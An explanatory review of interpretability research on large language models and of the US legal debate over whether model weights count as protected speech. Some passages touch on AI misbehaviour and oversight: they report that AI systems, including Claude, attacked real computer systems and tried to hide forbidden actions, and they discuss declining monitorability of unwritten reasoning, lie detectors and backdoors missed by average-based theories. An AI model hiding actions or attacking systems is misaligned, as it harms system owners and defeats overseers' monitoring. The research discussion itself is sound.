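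Critics of the approach doubt that usefulness is a reliable guide. A lie detector can score perfectly on a test by looking for open statements of an intention to lie, then miss real deception. The Google DeepMind team gives this example and tells researchers to look for weaknesses in their own proxy tasks. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the proposal, replies that the team never explains how to tell when a task has stopped tracking the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that measuring success by interventions tends to drive out work that produces only understanding. It says natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description and the description may be false. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance how their theories would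 be used.

For anyone who wants to rely on a model, the most serious of these objections is the one in *Balancing Rigor and Utility* about losing sight of the goal. People need some idea of how the model lies to notice that a lie detector has stopped working, and the detector's score doesn't give them that. The complaint about autoencoders seems too harsh, since they helped auditing agents find faults that the agents' other tools had missed or made harder to find. Newton's example is also less persuasive for a team that is unsure how much time it has and especially values work that could produce useful results within a few years.

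In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team had substantially changed its priorities over the past year. The team had focused mainly on trying to fully understand models by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

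Lindsey's first reason is that present-day safety work needs interpretability. People have been able to monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspecting activations could make up for some of this loss. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did and to be able to explain this to the public.

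These changes of aim are good evidence that experts don't expect a complete account of a leading model soon, but weaker evidence that such an account is impossible. Researchers can move to more urgent work without concluding that their earlier work would have failed. Partial knowledge also suits some of the new priorities better than others. It can often explain a single event, which is what an investigation after an incident needs, but catching misbehaviour that nobody has seen before comes closer to requiring a claim about every case.

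### Accounts above the level of parts

People may not need to understand every part if they have a good higher-level description. A driver can rely on a pressure gauge without tracking the molecules in a tyre. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a theory of this kind for neural networks, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe training, internal representations and performance through a few overall quantities. They say the theory should deliberately leave out most details, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use. They expect it to relate to mechanistic interpretability as physics does to biology.

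They also argue that the main obstacle to understanding deep learning is complexity, not opacity, because researchers can measure every weight and activation. Physics has often dealt with such complexity. One of their examples of progress is scaling laws, simple formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as engineers add data and computing power. With such a law, engineers can estimate how well a model will predict text before they train it.

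Such a law doesn't predict what the model will write. The theory that Simon and colleagues have in mind predicts averages accurately but gives no strict guarantees about the worst case. Averages describe gases extremely well because the differences between molecules largely cancel. If 286,000 neurons each added a small independent error, the errors would largely cancel too, and their total would typically be about 0.2% of what it would be if they all pointed the same way. But training makes neurons work together, and a hidden trigger can change many of them at once, so a theory that predicts averages very well could still miss a backdoor.

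Other high-level accounts deal more directly with behaviour. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind's team, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason at length with the ordinary model it was based on. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the beginning of certain sentences, such as those starting with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to correct itself. The ordinary model could correct itself fairly well once someone wrote "Wait" for it, but was bad at identifying when to do so. The researchers then let the ordinary model write and used the reasoning model only to determine when it should go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

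The resulting short explanation is that much of what the model learned in training was when to use abilities it already had. People can use this explanation to predict, for instance, that a well-timed prompt should improve the ordinary model. But it doesn't explain the abilities themselves, so it makes the difference between the two models intelligible, but not either model.

The J-space is a candidate for a higher-level account of a model's internals. Anthropic describes it as a mental workspace for thoughts that do not appear in Claude's output. If most important decisions passed through the workspace, people could follow those decisions by watching a small part of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved tool for this, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every position in its sample of texts equal weight, although some positions contribute mostly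 noise. The new version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster, and combines the matrices, mostly discarding the bad ones. In preliminary tests, it more reliably found the intermediate concepts a model used in its reasoning.

A better lens would not bring more of the model's computation into the workspace. Sonnet 4.5 kept writing good Spanish after researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, so at least some of its abilities don't depend on that workspace. For a higher-level account to make the whole model intelligible, researchers would have to show when the lower-level details can be ignored. They could do this by changing details that the account leaves out and checking that the behaviour it describes stays the same. Causal abstraction provides the method, but nobody has a higher-level account of a whole language model to test.

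### The tests applied to a large language model

Whether partial interpretability makes a model intelligible depends on the test. The table applies the earlier tests to a leading language model as researchers understand it in December 2026.

| Test | Result | Would understanding more parts help? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Fails | No |
| Decomposability | Fails | Only if it extended to every weight |
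| Algorithmic transparency | Fails | Not directly |
| Absence of epistemic opacity | Fails | Only when nothing relevant was missing |
| Low opacity | Passes in part | Yes |
| Functional transparency | Passes for a few behaviours | Yes, if people also learned how the parts combine |
| Structural transparency | Passes in part for a few behaviours | Yes |
| Run transparency | Passes in part | Yes |
| Intelligibility | Passes for some behaviours | Only if it led to simpler descriptions |
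| Mechanistic explanation | Passes in part for some phenomena | Yes, one phenomenon at a time |
| Real pattern | Passes | It could reveal further patterns |

No amount of labelling would make a large model simulatable, because a person would still have to do every multiplication. A person could work through a short summary of the model by hand, but they would be simulating the summary rather than the model. Decomposability requires an intuitive explanation for every parameter, but most existing explanations are of neurons or features. Algorithmic transparency concerns training, so even a perfect account of a finished model would not provide it. Learning mechanics might one day help with algorithmic transparency, although Lipton asked for guarantees and the theory is meant to describe averages.

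A large model remains epistemically opaque in Humphreys's sense until people know every relevant element. Kästner and Crook's standard depends on a person's goals and is easier to meet. A customer who only wants to know whether a chatbot answers in French may already know enough. Under Beisbart's graded test, large models have become less opaque because it is now easier to find out why some outputs arise, although this progress doesn't count under the stricter tests.

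Researchers have functional transparency for fragments of a model, such as the two paths for addition. They do not know an algorithm for the whole model, and there may not be a single one worth writing down. Structural transparency is more limited, because circuit diagrams of large models still have error terms and mostly leave attention unexplained. Run transparency is in one way the easiest, since a developer can record every activation on a given prompt, though outsiders cannot do this if the model's weights are secret. Understanding the record is harder. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

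By de Regt's test, some descriptions of large models are already intelligible. A researcher who knows about the Golden Gate Bridge feature can say roughly what will happen when someone turns it up, without calculating anything. No comparable description lets people anticipate a model's behaviour in general, and adding millions of accurate labels could make this harder by giving them more to keep in mind. The argument from parts to whole is weakest here, because de Regt's test requires a description that people can use, and more labels would make the description more complete but not necessarily more usable.

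Mechanistic explanation works better because it always concerns a particular phenomenon. Researchers have broken behaviours into steps and found parts that carry out those steps. They have done much less to put the parts back together, which is Kästner and Crook's last stage. Nanda and colleagues could replace most of a small network's neurons with formulas and keep its accuracy. But the substitute for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, on prompts that researchers selected.

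Dennett's test is the easiest to pass, and large models contain many real patterns that people can use. But a real pattern can have exceptions, so a person who relies on one needs to know how much harm an exception would do. People can tolerate many more exceptions from a chatbot that drafts birthday messages than from one that controls a chemical plant.

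## The legal dispute over whether model weights are readable expression

In the United States, whether people can read a model's weights may affect whether the government can stop someone from publishing them. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". If a weight file is speech, a law limiting its publication must pass a demanding test in court. If the file is only a machine part, the government can restrict it much as it restricts other dangerous products.

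Judges first decide whether the First Amendment covers the thing being restricted. If it does, the test they apply depends on why the government wants to restrict it. A rule aimed at the content of speech normally has to pass strict scrutiny, meaning it must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. A rule aimed at something else, such as what a program does when it runs, has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, meaning it must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than necessary. A law against chatbots that criticise the government would be aimed at content, while a law against sharing weights because they help people make biological weapons would more plausibly be aimed at function.

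### Source code and its human readers

The older cases concern ordinary programs. A programmer writes source code in a language such as C or Java, which other programmers can read. A compiler converts it into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused it for both the source code and a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued and won. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that the district court compared source code to mathematical and musical notation. The court said much the same of object code, reasoning that it still contains the text of the source program.

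The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 1999 but was more cautious, leaving object code undecided. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, and that people write it partly for "human analysis and understanding". Later that year, Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the ruling and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. The government then loosened its rules, and the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to the district court in April 2000 without rehearing it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Lawyers still cite the withdrawn ruling, but it is not binding.

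Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on a website to show students how computers work. The export rules exempted encryption code printed in a book but generally required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin wrote for the Sixth Circuit that source code resembles a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Judges would consider the code's ability to control machines later, when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. The court did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

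The Second Circuit went further in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about defendants who had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, on a website. The court said that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would be as much speech as one in English. It added that experienced programmers often read object code, and that whether a work is speech does not depend on how easily people can understand it, citing Sanskrit as a language most people cannot read. The court also said that a programmer's commands to a computer are never protected speech, but messages to a program's user sometimes are, and code shared with another programmer can be.

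The film studios still won, because a program can act at the click of a mouse without anyone understanding it, while a recipe needs a cook who understands it. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it, which the government can ban because it opens jail cells, whatever the slogan says. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program. Showing that weights are readable would not, by itself, give people a right to publish them.

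### Kerr's padlock

The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected to the reasoning in *Junger* soon after the ruling. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr imagines someone who has designed a new kind of padlock and wants to explain how it works. The designer could write a book about it, but people would learn much more by playing with the lock and taking it apart. The lock is therefore "the most efficient and precise means" of communicating ideas about itself, which is what the Sixth Circuit had said of source code and cryptography.

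Everything else also teaches people about itself. Robbing a bank shows people how to rob a bank, and kicking someone in the shins shows them what a kick in the shins is. If this were enough to make something speech, everything would be speech, and the law could no longer separate speech from conduct.

Kerr's objection is convincing against the Sixth Circuit's reason but less so against its result, because source code has conventional meaning and a padlock's springs and pins do not. A programmer who names a variable "distance" relies on the reader to know an English word and the rules of a programming language. *Encryption Source Code* (2000) reports Lee Tien's proposal to presumptively protect any act in which a speaker intends to produce understanding through the conventional meaning of what they say. This is close to Grice's account of meaning. Source code sent to a colleague passes the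 test, but a padlock does not.

Weights produced by ordinary training are more like the padlock. To learn about a network from its weights, people run it, switch parts off and see what changes.

### Arguments that weights are not speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights serve mainly as instructions to machines and that people do not generally use them to express ideas to one another. Their form is also unsuitable for communication, even between experts. Rozenshtein prints the source code for a toy model beside some of its weights. Anyone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with sophisticated tools.

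One could reply that the law protects scientific data, even though the raw output of a seismograph is as hard to read as weights. Rozenshtein answers that people use such data to describe something, whereas they use weights mainly to make a computer do something. Restricting weights could still violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, though most people use models through a company's servers. Someone could also publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. The First Amendment would cover that act, but the government could win under intermediate scrutiny.

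Rozenshtein also praises courts for not repeating the Bernstein district court's claim about object code, but overlooks the Second Circuit's remark that experienced programmers often read object code. Still, a difference between weights and object code supports Rozenshtein's argument. Object code is translated from something a programmer wrote, so a patient reader can recover some of the programmer's choices, whereas training produces weights without any such text.

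In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024), a defence of the California safety bill SB 1047, Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue that no human writes model weights and no human can read them. They cite the months of work and large computing resources that leading experts needed to begin interpreting one medium-sized model. They conclude that weights fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct, because nobody designs them to convey "a particularized message" and people who looked at them would be unlikely to understand one.

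The model was probably Claude 3 Sonnet. If so, the example supports their claim even more strongly than they suggest, because the researchers interpreted the model's activations, not its weights.

*Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026), a conference paper held by the University of Illinois, reaches the same conclusion. It argues that sharing weights is conduct because weights are predominantly functional and people do not use them as a medium of communication. It treats a model's outputs separately, since people may have a right to receive those even if the weights are not speech. It also cites security research that treats weights as valuable operational assets that others may steal or misuse.

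### Arguments that weights are speech

In early 2024, the US government asked for views on models whose weights are widely available. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a reply that other civil-society organisations and prominent academics signed. According to Rozenshtein, the signatories relied on the source code cases to warn that courts might find that export controls on weights raise First Amendment problems and "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

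The worry about science is reasonable, because much interpretability research uses open-weight models and other researchers need the same weights to check the results. But scientists also need viruses and telescopes, and needing a thing for research does not make it speech. The comment's argument is a better reason to write narrow export rules than to classify weights as expression.

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) makes a more ambitious argument that doesn't require anyone to read weights. He distinguishes an AI system's algorithms, which carry out steps, from its weights, which are data. In a large language model, these data encode a huge collection of speech that people chose, often with great care. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's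 speech is expressive. Paradis concludes that the model, like its training material, is pure speech, and that laws on its size, development or distribution should face strict scrutiny. For a model trained on protein structures or Go moves, he assumes only the protection that scientific data generally receive.

Paradis argues that a model can carry a point of view, since one trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. In reply to the claim that weights are unintelligible, he points out that nobody can read the marks on a CD or the encoded form of a digital image without a machine, yet both can hold protected speech. The law also protects music, which has no literal meaning.

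The distinction between data and instructions is of limited help because weights resemble both. Like data, they do nothing until a program loads them, but they also determine what the network does, as instructions would. In the two-neuron network, changing the output weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and −1 makes the network compute x1 − x2 instead of the distance, although the program that runs it stays the same. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, say flatly that models are not code. If they are right, both sides can use the rulings on code only as analogies.

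Paradis's argument about curation is stronger. A person who selects poems for an anthology expresses something by the choice, and a developer who selects training texts may do so too. But a reader of the anthology gets the poems, and a CD player recovers the recorded music. Weights generally do not give back the training texts, as Paradis accepts, and nobody selected most of the answers a model produces. He asks at what point encoding speech in a model strips it of protection. There may be no exact point, but the case for protection is weaker the less the recipient can recover of what the developer chose.

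### The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files

A February 2026 ruling makes it harder to argue that model weights are protected expression because code in general is. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with 3D printers. New Jersey made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in the state any file that can program a printer to make a gun or its parts. Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming First Amendment protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

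Krause adopted Kerr's argument and rejected the comparison with a musical score. Playing a score is always expressive, she reasoned, while code can make something inexpressive happen. She found aeronautical charts a closer comparison. Courts have declined to protect these charts, even though they convey information, because pilots rely on them as tools. Pilots can read the charts, so readability was not enough for protection, although the two questions are often conflated in the dispute over weights.

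Under Krause's test, judges consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what, if anything, the code communicates. The company had not explained enough about its files for the court to apply the test, so it lost without the court deciding whether the files were speech. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

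The company has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the appeals courts now disagree about when to consider what code does. The Sixth Circuit considers this after deciding that the First Amendment covers the code, and the Third Circuit considers it before. They also say that gun files are "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. Someone could say the same of a weight file, so the Court's treatment of this argument could affect later cases about models. The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

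### Reading with instruments

Better interpretability tools make it easier for people to learn from weights. This could strengthen the claim that weights are speech, depending partly on whether using tools to recover information counts as reading.

Needing an instrument to read model weights does not rule them out as readable expression, because almost everyone reads digital text with a machine. But a CD player applies a published standard, and any working player recovers the same recording. Interpretability researchers have no such standard, and they discover things about the model that nobody put there for them to read.

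The claim that no human can read weights is still a risky basis for a legal rule. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has already examined a small network's raw weights and named the game the network plays. A court that denied protection only because weights were unreadable might have to reconsider as tools improved. The objection that nobody intended a message does not have this weakness. Also, if difficulty of comprehension does not take away protection, as the Second Circuit remarked, ease of comprehension should not create it.

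### Weights that researchers send one another

Some exchanges of weights have a much better claim to be speech than others. A teacher might print the six weights of the two-neuron network in a textbook to show how a network can compute a distance. This would be hard to distinguish from printing an equation, because the teacher chose each number and readers who know the rule for a neuron can work out what each number contributes.

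A researcher might instead send a colleague the trained network that does addition modulo 113, with a note explaining how it uses trigonometry. The note is plainly speech. The colleague can check the note against the weights, as someone could check a book about locks against a lock, but Kerr would say that this doesn't make the weights speech. Under Krause's test, the researcher could reply that the sender and recipient are both people, that the purpose is to convey an idea, and that neither has a practical use for the network, which is a slow way to add small numbers. A judge could reasonably accept this argument.

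The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI are a harder case. Atkinson and colleagues mention a 2022 case in which the government conceded that code is expressive "if you write code so somebody can read it". Gao's team did not write the weights, but they chose a training method so that people could follow the resulting circuits. In Dipert's terms, that choice brings the circuits closer to being artefacts. But the team did not choose the circuit that matches quotation marks, or mean anything by it.

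None of this helps much with the public release of a leading model. The company may hope some recipients will study the weights, but most people who download them want to run the model. Even if a court held that the researchers' exchanges were speech, a rule restricting all copies because of what the model can do would probably face only intermediate scrutiny. An exemption for small research models would make such a rule easier to defend.

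### Content that nobody intended

A network's internals may contain content that its makers never thought of, but the law doesn't always require a speaker to have a definite message. In *Junger*, Martin noted that the Supreme Court has called the paintings of Jackson Pollock and the nonsense verse of Lewis Carroll "unquestionably shielded". So the test used by Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein may be too strict for some kinds of expression. But Pollock could look at a canvas and decide that it was finished, while developers approve a model based on its behaviour and test scores, usually without having seen most of its features. If they express anything by releasing the model, they express it through the model as a whole, not through features they have never noticed.

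In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) propose that something counts as a person's speech only if that person knows what they said when they said it. Programmers cannot predict the outputs of machine learning systems with certainty, so Austin and Levy conclude that these outputs are not the programmers' speech. Atkinson and colleagues also argue that the outputs of large models are generally not speech, because the models have no intention to communicate.

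Neither argument applies neatly to weights. A developer who publishes a weight file can know every number in it without understanding what the numbers represent, just as someone can copy out a Sanskrit poem exactly without understanding a word. Publishing weights passes Austin and Levy's test if the speaker only has to know the symbols. It mostly fails if the speaker also has to know what the symbols convey, because developers know little of what a large model's weights represent. Austin and Levy say that the exact words a speaker utters are the speech, even if the audience misunderstands them, but they had no need to consider a speaker who doesn't understand the symbols.

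A developer who used interpretability to find an unexpected circuit could publish the weights to show it to others. Publishing would then have a communicative purpose, even though nobody had intended the circuit. Similarly, a seismograph's trace is nobody's expression when the machine draws it, but a scientist can publish the trace to show that an earthquake happened. The developer's communicative purpose would extend only to the part of the model they understood and wanted to show. For a large model, this would be a small fraction of the file, and the government could argue that, like a slogan on a skeleton key, it is attached to something the law may restrict because of what it does.
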